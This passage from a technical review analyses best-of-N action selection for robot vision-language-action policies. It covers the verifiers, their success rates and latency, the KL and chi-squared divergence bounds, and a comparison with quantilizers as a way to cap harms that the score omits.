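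This takes little compute, but the candidates no longer come from the base policy. Suppose half the samples pass an obstacle 3 cm to the left and half pass it 3 cm to the right. The fitted Gaussian is centred on the obstacle with a standard deviation of 3 cm, so about a quarter of the new candidates fall within 1 cm of the centre, where the policy proposed nothing. The candidates also share one gripper command, so a RoboMonkey scorer cannot correct it if the vote chooses the wrong one. Much of V-GPS's improvement came from correcting when the gripper opened.

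*Verify, Act, Distill* widens the range of candidates less drastically, for a policy that starts from random noise. It draws one of eight candidates from ordinary noise and the other seven from noise with a standard deviation 1.2 times as large, so at least one candidate comes from the policy's own distribution.

### RoboMonkey's results

On the four unfamiliar tasks described earlier, run on a real WidowX, OpenVLA succeeded in 14 of 40 trials (35%) by itself and 24 of 40 (60%) with RoboMonkey. With so few trials, the gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 46 percentage points. OpenVLA by itself never put the banana in the yellow basket, apparently because it confused the two yellow objects. With RoboMonkey, it improved on that task and gained over 20 points on stacking cups and lifting a hammer.

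In SIMPLER, average success rose by 9 points to 47.5%, with the largest gain, 19 points, on the eggplant task. Kwok and colleagues tried six combinations of sample counts and reported the best for each task, so this gain is probably somewhat inflated, as the V-GPS simulation results were. Varying the scorer's training data gives better evidence that the scorer matters. As the number of training comparisons grew, success in SIMPLER rose from 37.5%, about the level of OpenVLA alone, to 46.3%.

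With both the policy and the scorer fine-tuned for the ten long tasks in LIBERO, selection raised average success from 49.8% to 56.5%. One task, putting soup and sauce in a basket, accounts for about a third of this gain, and two tasks did not improve.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) later argued in *VeriSpace* that two grasps that differ by a few millimetres are hard to tell apart from images alone. Their scorer also receives a depth map, and learns to reason about contact, clearance and progress toward the goal before it gives a score. It raised OpenVLA's success in SIMPLER by 18 points, 13 more than the best earlier method.

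### What an oracle can and cannot show

RoboMonkey's best-known result is that choosing among 10,000 candidate actions cut OpenVLA's action error by 59.3%. The experiment used no robot or learned scorer. Kwok and colleagues generated up to 10,000 actions at each of 1,000 recorded states, then assumed an oracle that knows the demonstrated action and always picks the candidate nearest to it.

The error e fell with the number of candidates k roughly as a power law:

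log e ≈ log a + b · log k

If this line held from a single action, the 59.3% figure would imply b ≈ −0.10. Each doubling of k would then cut the error by about 6.5%, and 16 candidates would cut it by about 24%. A robot that has time to score only a few dozen candidates therefore cannot get most of the improvement seen at 10,000.

The oracle gives an upper limit because it chooses using the right answer. It shows that the set contains a good candidate, but a real scorer has to find that candidate without the answer. The best of about 100 uniformly random actions was closer to the demonstration than OpenVLA's most likely action. Yet when Nakamoto and colleagues used a real critic to choose among random actions, the robot never succeeded.

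Geometry explains some of the trend. If k points are scattered evenly in d dimensions, the distance from a fixed target to the nearest point shrinks roughly as k^(−1/d). An arm movement has six dimensions, excluding the gripper, so halving the distance takes about 2⁶ = 64 times as many points. This holds whatever produced the points, so a power law of this kind is not by itself evidence that the policy knows much about the task.

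Learned scorers achieve only part of the available improvement. With 64 OpenVLA candidates, RoboMonkey's scorer cut the error by 21% compared with the most likely action, while the V-GPS critic cut it by 6%. With other policies, RoboMonkey's scorer cut the error by 15.3% for Octo, 8% for CogACT and 5.3% for SpatialVLA.

Even this comparison favors RoboMonkey, because its scorer was trained to predict exactly this measure, distance to the demonstration, while the V-GPS critic was trained to predict return. The test states also came from the same collection as the training comparisons. The ceiling applies only to action error, and a candidate's distance from the demonstration doesn't determine whether it completes the task.

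### Fit between instruction and action

A robot can also move precisely but do the wrong thing. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a scorer for this problem, CoVer, and a complete system built around it, CoVer-VLA.

CoVer turns the camera image and instruction into one vector f, and a sequence of recent and proposed actions into another vector a. Both have length 1, and their inner product is the score s. Training takes a batch of B recorded examples and asks the model to match each instruction and image with its own actions. For example i, half of the loss is

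−log [ exp(s_ii) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_iB)) ]

where s_ij compares the instruction and image of example i with the actions of example j. The other half does the same in reverse, matching actions to instructions. The loss falls when matching pairs score high and mismatched pairs score low, so the method needs no recorded failures. The final model has a billion parameters, and training used batches of 32,768 examples, with 16 rewordings of each Bridge V2 instruction.

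The score measures whether an action resembles what a demonstrator did in a similar scene with a similar instruction. Like RoboMonkey's score, it contains no information about whether the action will succeed. Most of the mismatched actions in a batch come from other scenes and tasks, so the model is probably better at rejecting actions for the wrong task than at telling a good grasp from a near miss. Even on the easier test of separating demonstrated actions from randomly sampled ones, it recognised only 78% of the demonstrated actions, and about a quarter of the actions it accepted were wrong.

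CoVer-VLA also uses language to generate candidates. Before the robot moves, GPT-4o rewrites the instruction in eight ways based on the scene. At each decision, the policy generates five action chunks for each rewording, 40 in all. CoVer scores every chunk against the user's original instruction, selects the rewording with the highest average score, and then selects the highest-scoring chunk from that group.

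One test instruction was "Strategically position the energy can on the wide platter", in a scene where a red cola can could easily be mistaken for the Red Bull can. GPT-4o's rewordings included placing the blue can on the yellow plate, which is much easier to follow. In an oracle test like RoboMonkey's, rewording the instruction led to lower error than repeated sampling or a fitted Gaussian, and combining rewording with repeated sampling lowered the error further.

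All the SIMPLER tests used deliberately awkward instructions of this kind:

| Policy and selection | Four familiar tasks | Three unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 41.5% | 29.7% |
| π0 with one random rewording | 42.3% | 28.7% |
| π0 trained on reworded instructions | 44.0% | 48.7% |
| π0 with CoVer | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| π0 trained on reworded instructions, with CoVer | 65.5% | 62.0% |
| π0 with RoboMonkey | 7.5% | 24.7% |

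Kwok, Zhang and colleagues conclude that training a verifier can be a better use of data than training the policy. Their headline gains of 22 and 13 points compare the fifth row with the third, so the better system had both the verifier and the extra policy training. CoVer alone still outperforms the extra policy training by 13 and 12 points, which supports the claim. They estimate that the verifier also took about a quarter as much computation to train.

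The table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better ranking of actions and how much from clearer instructions, because no version of the system used CoVer to rank actions proposed under the original wording alone. GPT-4o also supplies visual knowledge that π0 lacks, such as the colour of a Red Bull can. A user who gives plain instructions would probably see a smaller gain.

The system also did better on two real tasks, where its success rate was 30 and 60 points higher than that of a π0 trained on reworded instructions. On three tasks in PolaRiS, a simulated benchmark, it raised the success rate of π0.5 from 3.8% to 13.1%, with most of the gain coming from one task, scrubbing a pan.

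The last row of the table shows how badly a scorer can transfer. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because RoboMonkey's scorer learned from OpenVLA's proposals, which differ from π0's, and because it rates single steps, so selection can break up a coherent chunk. Another group's comparison suggests that the way RoboMonkey generates its candidates may contribute. On π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens, the same type of scorer reached 50.7% in SIMPLER when it chose among whole chunks sampled from the policy, with no Gaussian and no gripper vote, compared with 46.9% for the policy alone. That test used ordinary instructions and further training of the policy, so it isn't a clean comparison, but the scorer was clearly of some use outside OpenVLA.

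### The policy's own confidence

That comparison comes from *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Their method, MG-Select, runs the policy a second time with the instruction, the joint readings or both hidden, and measures how much the prediction changes, so it uses no separate scorer.

For token i of a candidate action, let P_i be the policy's distribution over possible tokens given all the inputs, and Q_i its distribution with some inputs hidden. Both also depend on the candidate's earlier tokens. The score is

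C = sum over i of KL(Q_i ‖ P_i)

where KL(Q ‖ P) is the average of log(Q/P) under Q. Suppose a token can only mean "left" or "right", and the policy without the instruction gives each a probability of 0.5. If the instruction changes this to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51. If it changes it only to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.02. By default, MG-Select adds up the first five tokens, draws four candidates, and executes the one with the highest total.

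A high score therefore means that the policy is confident and that its confidence depends on the hidden input. The action may still fail, for example because the policy confidently misinterpreted the instruction.

Jang and colleagues present the method as needing no extra training, but their best results come from a policy that they trained further with inputs randomly hidden. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, they measured the two parts separately:

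| RoboCasa, 100 demonstrations per task | Pick-and-place tasks | All 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 17.0% | 40.2% |
| With MG-Select | 22.6% | 43.7% |
| With the extra training | 28.5% | 42.7% |
| With both | 31.0% | 48.1% |

On pick-and-place tasks, most of the 14-point gain comes from the extra training. Selection matters more in the average over all tasks. Choosing the candidate the policy gave the highest probability reached 46.8% on that average, so hiding the inputs added little more than a point.

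The SIMPLER result, a rise from 46.9% to 50.3%, is weaker evidence for the score. The formula gives every candidate the same value at the first token, because there are no earlier tokens at that point. A score based on the first token alone should therefore tie all the candidates and provide no basis for choosing among them. Yet when Jang and colleagues tried this, success averaged 52.1%, higher than with five tokens. The improvement in SIMPLER could therefore come entirely from the extra training and the way they sampled actions.

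On a real Franka arm, success rose from 37.5% to 47.9% on familiar tasks with the extra training, and from 53.1% to 71.9% on unfamiliar tasks without it. The second gain is six more successes in 32 trials, which could be due to chance. Jang and colleagues also searched over the sampling temperature, the value of N, which inputs to hide, and a smoothing temperature, and reported the best combination for each policy.

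*DiVeR* retests MG-Select on different policies in RoboCasa, with 16 candidates. MG-Select raised π0.5's success rate from 43.1% to 51.3% but lowered π0's from 32.2% to 28.6%. Jang and colleagues designed the method for policies that output tokens, and these two generate actions from noise, so the retest is a test of how far the idea extends, not a failed replication.

### Learning from the policy's own attempts

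A more direct signal is whether the robot succeeded. Hsieh and colleagues trained their scorer on 100 attempts per simulated task by the frozen policy, labeling every action in a successful attempt positive and every action in a failed one negative. Unlike a distance label, this label can reward an action that no demonstrator used. But a failed attempt may contain many good actions before the one that ruined it, and those are labeled negative too.

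*DiVeR* gives more weight to states where the policy's candidate actions disagree. When an arm moves through open space, the candidates are similar, so the choice among them has little effect on the outcome. They differ more just before a grasp. On four real tasks, the base policy succeeded in 58.3% of trials, a scorer that weighted all states equally reached 65.6%, and the scorer with *DiVeR*'s weighting reached 71.9%.

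Such scorers can be very small. The one from Hsieh and colleagues has 845,000 parameters, including a part that summarises the last few observations and actions, and DiVeR's has about 66,000. Both reuse features the policy has already computed. But training them requires first running the robot and recording its failures, and Hsieh and colleagues trained a separate scorer for each task.

### How long selection takes

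Selection adds the time needed to generate extra candidates and the time needed to score them. Nakamoto and colleagues measured both together for V-GPS with Octo-small:

| Candidates | Seconds per step | Relative to Octo-small alone |
|---|---|---|
| Octo-small alone | 0.075 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 1.28 |
| 50 | 0.120 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 0.160 | 2.12 |

The WidowX in their experiments takes a new action every 0.2 seconds, so even 100 candidates fit within the interval without slowing the robot. This depends on a small policy that can generate many actions in one batch. The OpenVLA code they used could not do this and needed a full pass for each candidate. At the 0.15 seconds per action that Kwok and colleagues measured on an H100 chip, 50 candidates would take about 7.5 seconds per step.

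RoboMonkey is much faster than that but still slow for a robot. Its fitted Gaussian and a custom serving program cut the time for 16 candidates to about 650 milliseconds, of which the 7-billion-parameter scorer takes about 350. That allows 1.5 decisions per second. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so a movement of 100 actions would take 65 seconds, compared with 20 seconds at the WidowX's usual rate. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that the system may not suit tasks that need fast control.

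The other systems' times come from different machines, so the useful comparison is within each row:

| System and base policy | Candidates | Policy alone | With selection | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMonkey, OpenVLA | 16 | 0.13 s | 0.65 s | H100 |
| RoboMonkey's scorer only, π0-FAST | 4 | 0.62 s | 1.19 s | RTX A6000 |
| MG-Select, π0-FAST | 4 | 0.62 s | 0.88 s | RTX A6000 |
| CoVer, π0.5 | 16 | 0.06 s | 0.45 s | RTX 5090 |
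| Hsieh and colleagues, π0.5 | 2 | 0.68 s | 0.72 s | H100, including the simulator |

CoVer's own computation adds only 8 milliseconds to its 0.45-second total, because most of it runs in parallel with the policy. Generating candidates takes nearly all the rest. The experiments used 40 candidates, not 16, and extrapolating the measured times to 40 gives about 1.1 seconds. Rewording the instruction takes another 11 seconds, but only once, before the robot starts.

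General-purpose models are currently far too slow to score the candidates. Hsieh and colleagues had GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra choose between two candidates, which took 27.7 and 7.4 seconds per decision, respectively. Neither achieved a higher success rate than the small trained scorer.

Executing actions in chunks allows more time for selection. Hsieh and colleagues' real robot executes 15 actions per second and eight actions per decision, so it needs a new choice only every 0.53 seconds. A selection that took 0.45 seconds could just keep up if it ran while the arm was moving, but it would have to use an image taken near the start of the current chunk. Hsieh and colleagues instead send each request two actions before the chunk ends, so the image is more recent, but selection has only 0.13 seconds to finish before the arm has to wait.

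## How far does best-of-N move a robot from the policy it samples from?

Each extra candidate takes time and moves the robot's behaviour further from the base policy's. For the argmax rule, the distance depends almost entirely on N, whatever the robot, task or scorer. Most of the mathematics comes from research on language models, where the candidates are whole answers, but it requires only that the candidates are independent draws from one distribution.

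### How selection changes the odds

Let u be a candidate's quantile, meaning the share of the base policy's proposals in that state with lower scores. A candidate at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of what the policy might propose. If scores never tie, a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout. The best of N draws lands below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the chosen candidate, and since the base density is 1, this is also the density ratio:

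density ratio = N · u^(N−1)

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) uses the same density in a worked example. With N = 10, the policy's highest-scoring proposals become 10 times as likely, and a median proposal becomes about 51 times less likely. Only the top 23% of proposals, those above u = 0.77, become more likely.

The ratio never exceeds N, and a simple argument shows this even with ties or the softmax rule. The executed action is one of N draws, so the chance of executing any particular kind of action is at most N times the chance of proposing it in one draw. If the policy proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 draws, best-of-50 executes one at most 5% of the time. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this bound to prove that selection multiplies a scorer's error rate in comparing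 pairs of answers by at most N.

### KL and chi-squared divergence

The KL divergence is the average log ratio under the selection rule:

KL = log N + (N − 1) · E[log u]

For the chosen candidate, u^N is uniform between 0 and 1, so −N · log u has an average of 1 and E[log u] = −1/N. Therefore

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the ratio under the base policy. The ratio has an average of 1, so its variance is the average of its square minus 1:

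χ² = ∫ N² · u^(2N−2) du − 1 = N²/(2N − 1) − 1 = (N − 1)²/(2N − 1)

| N | Largest density ratio | Share of proposals that become more likely | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 0.19 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 23% | 1.40 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 50 | 8% | 2.93 | 24.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 5% | 3.62 | 49.3 |

The KL divergence of the best-of-N distribution from the policy grows logarithmically with N, while the chi-squared divergence grows roughly as N/2. Going from 50 candidates to 100 adds only 0.68 nats of KL but doubles the chi-squared divergence. Chi-squared squares the density ratio between the two distributions, so the few top-scoring candidates, with ratios close to N, dominate it.

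This matters when the scorer makes mistakes. If its root-mean-square error over the base policy's proposals is e, its average error on the chosen actions can be as large as e · √(1 + χ²), by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. This bound is 2.3e for N = 10, 5.0e for N = 50 and 7.1e for N = 100. The KL column understates the increase from N = 50 to N = 100.

### Ties and discrete actions

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which papers on language models had long quoted as exact, is only an upper bound when there are finitely many possible outputs. Their simplest example has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N picks the better one with probability 1 − 2^(−N), so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 2.93 nats at N = 50 and keeps growing with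 N.

This is because a discrete action covers a range of quantiles, from a to b, instead of a single point. Its density ratio is (b^N − a^N)/(b − a), which is the average of N · u^(N−1) over that range. Averaging flattens the peak near u = 1, which lowers the KL divergence. Tied scores have the same effect, because selection can't favour one tied action over another. If every candidate ties, the robot picks at random and the divergence is zero.

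In *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) extended the upper bound to tied scores and continuous outputs, and proved that the formula is exact when scores are continuous and no two outputs have the same score. The formula should therefore be exact or very nearly exact for policies that generate actions from noise, such as π0 and Octo, unless the critic gives many actions the same score.

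The formula may considerably overstate how far best-of-N moves OpenVLA, which outputs tokens. Beirami and colleagues proved that if no output has a probability above δ, the overstatement is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. At N = 50 this is 4,900δ, so the guarantee is useful only if every action has a probability far below 1 in 5,000. OpenVLA can express 256⁷ actions, but in an easy state it may put most of its probability on a few.

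A token-based policy also supplies what is needed for a better estimate. Let ε be the base policy's probability of the action that selection chose. The KL divergence is at most the average, over chosen actions, of

log { [1 − (1 − ε)^N] / ε }

For an action with ε = 0.3 and N = 50, this is 1.20 nats instead of 2.93.

Divergence that has levelled off as N grows can start rising again. In another of their examples, the best of five possible outputs has a probability of 0.0001. The divergence flattens early, then rises again around N = 10,000, when that output starts to appear among the candidates. A robot's behaviour could likewise look stable over a range of N and then change once N is large enough for the samples to include a rare, high-scoring action.

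### Could another rule do better for the same distance?

The usual benchmark is the policy π that maximises the average Q-value minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy μ. Setting the derivative to zero gives the KL-regularized optimum:

π(a) = μ(a) · exp(Q(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the trade-off from which Chen and colleagues derived their softmax rule.

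Best-of-N uses only the rank of each action's score, so an action gets the same boost whether it beats the next one narrowly or widely. Its density ratio is N · exp((N − 1) · log u), which makes it the exact regularized optimum for a different score, β(N − 1) · log u. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) make the general point in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that best-of-N is essentially the regularized policy for an order-preserving transformation of the score. Balasundaram and Rameshwar proved that best-of-N matches the regularized policy for the original score only if the scores have a maximum and thin out exponentially below it, with an average shortfall of β(N − 1). A real critic is unlikely to produce exactly this distribution.

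Best-of-N loses little when the scores are bell-shaped. Mroueh proved that if the scores have Gaussian-like tails with standard deviation σ, no rule can raise the average score by more than σ · √(2 · KL). The regularized optimum reaches this limit when the scores are exactly Gaussian. The best of 50 Gaussian draws averages 2.25σ above the mean, and the limit at the same KL, 2.93 nats, is 2.42σ. For N = 10, the figures are 1.54σ and 1.67σ. Best-of-N therefore gets over 90% of the possible gain in both cases.

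It can do much worse when there are only a few distinct outcomes. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) has an example with three outputs, worth 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Working it through for N = 10 gives:

| Rule | Worst output | Middle output | Best output | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.09 |
| Best-of-10 | 6% | 54% | 40% | 0.42 |
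| Regularized optimum at the same KL (1.23 nats) | 25% | 13% | 62% | 0.53 |

When the best output is missing from the ten draws, best-of-N nearly always picks the middle one, which is hardly better than the worst. The optimum depends on the sizes of the rewards and shifts more probability to the best output. By N = 50, the best output is usually among the draws, and best-of-N's average reward of 0.77 is almost equal to the optimum's 0.78.

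Simulations in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) support the same conclusion. With more than 1,000 possible outputs and randomly chosen distributions, best-of-N stayed within 0.01 nats of the optimum for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, the gap was still below 0.5 nats. The paper also proved that the two rules become equivalent for very long sequences of independent tokens, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended this to sequences with memory. Both proofs require N to grow exponentially with the length of the sequence, so they give little reason to expect the same for a robot choosing among 50 actions.

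The softmax rule approaches the optimum more directly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, for scores between 0 and 1, the remaining divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/N. With N = 50, this bound is about 0.005 nats at β = 1 but about 110 nats at β = 0.1, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Either bound could apply to a V-GPS critic at β = 1, depending on whether its scores for the candidates span one point or ten.

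As N grows with β fixed, the softmax rule converges to the regularized optimum, so its distance from the base policy levels off, while the distance for best-of-N with continuous scores keeps growing. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) derives bounds for finite N that reflect the softmax rule's limit, whereas an earlier bound depended only on the range of the scores.

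### An episode contains many decisions

A language model may pick one answer and stop, but a robot repeats the selection throughout an episode. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's probabilities for each action and the world's probabilities for each resulting observation. The world responds to a given action in the same way under both policies, so its factors cancel in the ratio. The chain rule then gives, for an episode of T decisions,

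KL(episode) = sum over decisions of the average KL at each ≤ T · [log N − (N − 1)/N]

Beirami and colleagues proved the same kind of bound for language models that choose the best of N continuations block by block. For robots, the number of actions executed per decision makes an enormous difference. The table applies the bound to a 60-step episode, which lasts 12 seconds on the WidowX:

| System | N | Actions per decision | Decisions | Bound per decision (nats) | Bound per episode (nats) |
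|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-GPS (Nakamoto and colleagues) | 50 | 1 | 60 | 2.93 | 176 |
| VGAS (Xu and colleagues) | 8 | 20 | 3 | 1.20 | 3.6 |
| Hsieh and colleagues | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0.19 | 1.5 |

Choosing the best of 50 complete episodes would allow only 2.93 nats in total, and it would take about 10⁷⁷ complete episodes to allow 176 nats. Selecting at every step can move the robot much further because it can combine 60 choices, each fairly unusual for the base policy, into a sequence the policy would almost never produce by itself. This helps performance when the scorer is right. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that choosing part by part is far more efficient than choosing among whole sequences if the reward is a sum of independent parts.

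Repeating the selection at every step also compounds the scorer's mistakes. If the policy proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 draws at every step, the base policy executes it at least once in 5.8% of 60-step episodes. If the scorer always ranks that action first, best-of-50 executes it at least once in 95% of episodes, even though no single decision makes it more than 50 times as likely.

### Distance from which policy?

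All these figures measure the distance from the distribution that supplied the candidates, and this may not be the policy the robot would otherwise run. The full density ratio is a product:

selected / deployed = (selected / sampled) × (sampled / deployed)

N limits only the first factor.

The most common difference is temperature. OpenVLA usually runs with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, but Kwok and colleagues sample their candidates at a positive temperature. Greedy decoding gives one action a probability of 1 and every other action 0, so the KL divergence from it is infinite if the robot has any chance of taking another action. To restore the greedy policy, the engineer has to turn off sampling as well as set N to 1.

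Even if the deployed policy samples, a higher temperature can change the odds substantially before any selection. Suppose a token has three possible values with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the rarest value is about 7.4 times as likely. Best-of-50 could then make it up to 50 times more likely again, or about 370 times as likely as in the original policy.

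With flow policies, the candidates usually come from the deployed policy, but not if the software widens the noise, as *Verify, Act, Distill* does for seven of its eight candidates. Increasing the standard deviation by a factor of 1.2 shifts the distribution by only 0.038 nats per noise value. But a chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each takes 350 noise values, so each widened candidate would start about 13 nats from the policy's own distribution, compared with 1.2 nats for choosing the best of eight.

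RoboMonkey draws its final candidates from a fitted Gaussian, so N limits the distance from that Gaussian, not from OpenVLA. Its majority vote on the gripper also changes the action probabilities. If the policy closes the gripper with probability 0.7, a majority vote over five samples closes it with probability 0.84. This shift doesn't involve a scorer, and the KL formula doesn't include it.

CoVer-VLA samples actions under eight wordings of the instruction, so the reference is a mixture of the policy's behaviour under all eight. Choosing among 40 candidates can still make an action at most 40 times as likely as it was under that mixture. But if one rewording sends the arm to a different can, the robot may do something extremely unlikely under the user's own wording, and no choice of N limits how unlikely it can be.

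For a safety argument, I would first check whether engineers tested the same policy that the robot samples from in deployment. If they tested the robot with greedy decoding and then deployed it with sampling and selection, the best-of-N bound does not limit how far the deployed policy is from the tested one.

### What a small KL divergence does not establish

KL divergence measures changes in the probabilities of actions, not in their physical effects. Suppose 50 candidate movements all lie within a tenth of a millimetre of one another, and the critic gives each a slightly different score. Best-of-50 still moves 2.93 nats from the base policy, but the arm does practically the same thing, so a large divergence can be harmless. V-GPS raised Octo's success rate from 24% to 44%. Counting only success and failure, that is a divergence of about 0.1 nats, while the action sequences could differ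 by 176 nats over 60 steps.

Small divergences can also be dangerous, because divergence doesn't measure how much harm an action would cause. With N = 2, the divergence is at most 0.19 nats per decision, whether a dropped mug would land on a cushion or a stone floor. If the policy proposes letting go of the mug too early in 10% of draws, and the scorer rates that action above the alternatives, the robot will do it 19% of the time.

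*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a paper about language models, uses an example to show that staying closer to the base policy is not always safer. In the example, the base policy has three equally likely outputs, all worthless, but the scorer gives the second a score of 1. The scorer therefore overrates the base policy by 0.33 on average. A policy that moves 0.280 nats from the base, mostly by favouring the first output, reduces this error to 0.15, while one that moves only 0.013 nats, but toward the second output, increases it to 0.40.

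A KL bound limits how much worse the scorer's average error can get. If the scorer's errors all lie within a range of width M, Wahi shows that the average error changes by at most M · √(KL/2). For a single decision, this limit is 0.31M with N = 2 and 0.84M with N = 10. With N = 50 it is 1.21M, which is uninformative because the average of errors in that range can't change by more than M anyway.

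## Is best-of-N action selection a form of quantilization?

Best-of-N is not a quantilizer, but it has the same kind of guarantee against harm because it never makes an action more than N times as likely as the original policy does. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that such an agent's score may omit something its designers care about. A system told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash, because its score doesn't count crashes. Robot scorers have similar gaps. The V-GPS critic was trained to predict time to completion, and that target doesn't penalize a fast movement for scratching the table.

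### Taylor's rule and its guarantee

A quantilizer needs a base distribution μ, a score and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the base probability, and samples from those in proportion to μ:

π(a) = μ(a)/q for actions in the top fraction, and 0 for all others

If the cut-off falls partway through one action's probability, that action gets the remaining probability. With q = 1, the rule samples from the base distribution μ. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches always choosing the highest-scoring action that has nonzero probability under μ. In Taylor's proposal, μ could describe how likely a person is to take each action. A robot policy trained on human demonstrations is an estimate of such a distribution.

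Let c(a) be the harm an action does that the score ignores, and assume that it is never negative. Since π(a) never exceeds μ(a)/q,

E_π[c] = Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (μ(a)/q) · c(a) = E_μ[c] / q

A quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 10 times the base's when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01. The proof requires no other assumption about c, so the designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful.

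Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher average score. If a rule makes some action M times as likely as the base does, and all the harm comes from that action, the rule causes M times the base's harm. To keep harm within 1/q times the base's for every possible c, a rule must therefore keep its density ratio at or below 1/q for every action. A rule maximizes its average score under that cap by raising the best action's probability to its limit, then the next best's, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does.

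Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that some familiar compromises have no such guarantee. One is to subtract a penalty for unusual actions from the score and always take the highest-scoring action. In a continuous action space, any single action has a base probability of zero, so neither the density ratio nor the possible harm is bounded.

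### Best-of-N has the same cap but a different shape

Best-of-N can make an action at most N times as likely as it is under the base policy, so the proof above also limits its expected harm to N times the base policy's. Best-of-10 has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

The two rules distribute probability differently below the cap. The quantilizer makes every action in the top tenth exactly 10 times as likely as it is under the policy, and never picks any other action. Best-of-10 reaches a factor of 10 only at the very top, and it has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of picking an action from outside the top tenth, because all ten draws can miss it.

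| Rule | Largest density ratio | KL (nats) | Average score quantile | Choice falls outside the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.909 | 35% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.950 | 0% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.246 | 4.1 | 1.40 | 0.877 | 59% |

The last row shows the quantilizer with the same KL divergence as best-of-10. A quantilizer's density ratio is 1/q wherever it is nonzero, so its KL divergence is log(1/q), and its average quantile is 1 − q/2.

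Which rule looks better depends on the measure of distance from the base policy. Best-of-10 chooses higher-scoring actions on average at equal KL, but the quantilizer does at an equal cap on the density ratio. For unknown harms the cap matters more, because it determines the worst case. A quantilizer with q = 2/(N + 1) has the same average quantile as best-of-N, but its cap is (N + 1)/2 rather than N, so best-of-N allows nearly twice as much harm in the worst case.

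Whether best-of-N causes more harm than a quantilizer depends on how the scorer ranks the harmful actions. Suppose 1% of the policy's proposals are harmful. If they are the top-scoring 1%, best-of-10 executes one 9.6% of the time, compared with 10% for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and 4.1% for one with q = 0.246. If they rank just below the top tenth, best-of-10 executes one 3.7% of the time, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 never does, and the one with q = 0.246 still does 4.1% of the time.

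The average quantile is also the probability that the chosen action outscores a fresh draw from the base policy. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* favours judging selection by this kind of win rate, measured by true preferences, and proves that earlier approaches are suboptimal by that standard. But a win rate doesn't measure how bad each loss is, so a slightly worse grasp counts the same as a broken wrist joint.

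### Picking at random among the top few

A robot can't compute exactly which of the policy's actions are in the top tenth, but it can estimate this from samples. It draws N candidates, keeps the k with the highest scores, and executes one of those at random. This approximates a quantilizer with q = k/N.

The cap holds exactly, even for small samples. The robot executes any given draw with probability at most 1/k, and there are N draws, so no action becomes more than N/k times as likely as under the base policy. Only the shape is approximate, and it improves as N and k grow together:

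| Rule | Largest density ratio | Average score quantile | Choice falls outside the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 10 | 0.909 | 35% |
| Random among the top 5 of 50 | 10 | 0.941 | 17% |
| Random among the top 10 of 100 | 10 | 0.946 | 12% |
| Exact quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 0.950 | 0% |

Picking at random among the top k of N sampled actions approximates a quantilizer, and best-of-N is the crudest case, k = 1. With V-GPS and Octo-small, picking among the top 5 of 50 would be a better approximation than best-of-10 and would take only about 24 milliseconds longer per step. It would also give higher average scores under the same worst-case bound.

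Softmax selection also spreads the choice over several candidates, but it weights them by the size of their scores instead of their rank. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes it as best-of-N with noise deliberately added to the scores. The noise for each score is a random number from a Gumbel distribution, multiplied by the temperature β, and choosing the candidate with the highest total then gives exactly the softmax probabilities.

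If the scores span a range R, the largest density ratio softmax selection can produce is

N / [1 + (N − 1) · exp(−R/β)]

With N = 50 and β = 1, this is 2.6 if the scores span one point and 49.9 if they span ten. So an engineer can't get a harm guarantee from β alone, but can get one directly from N/k.

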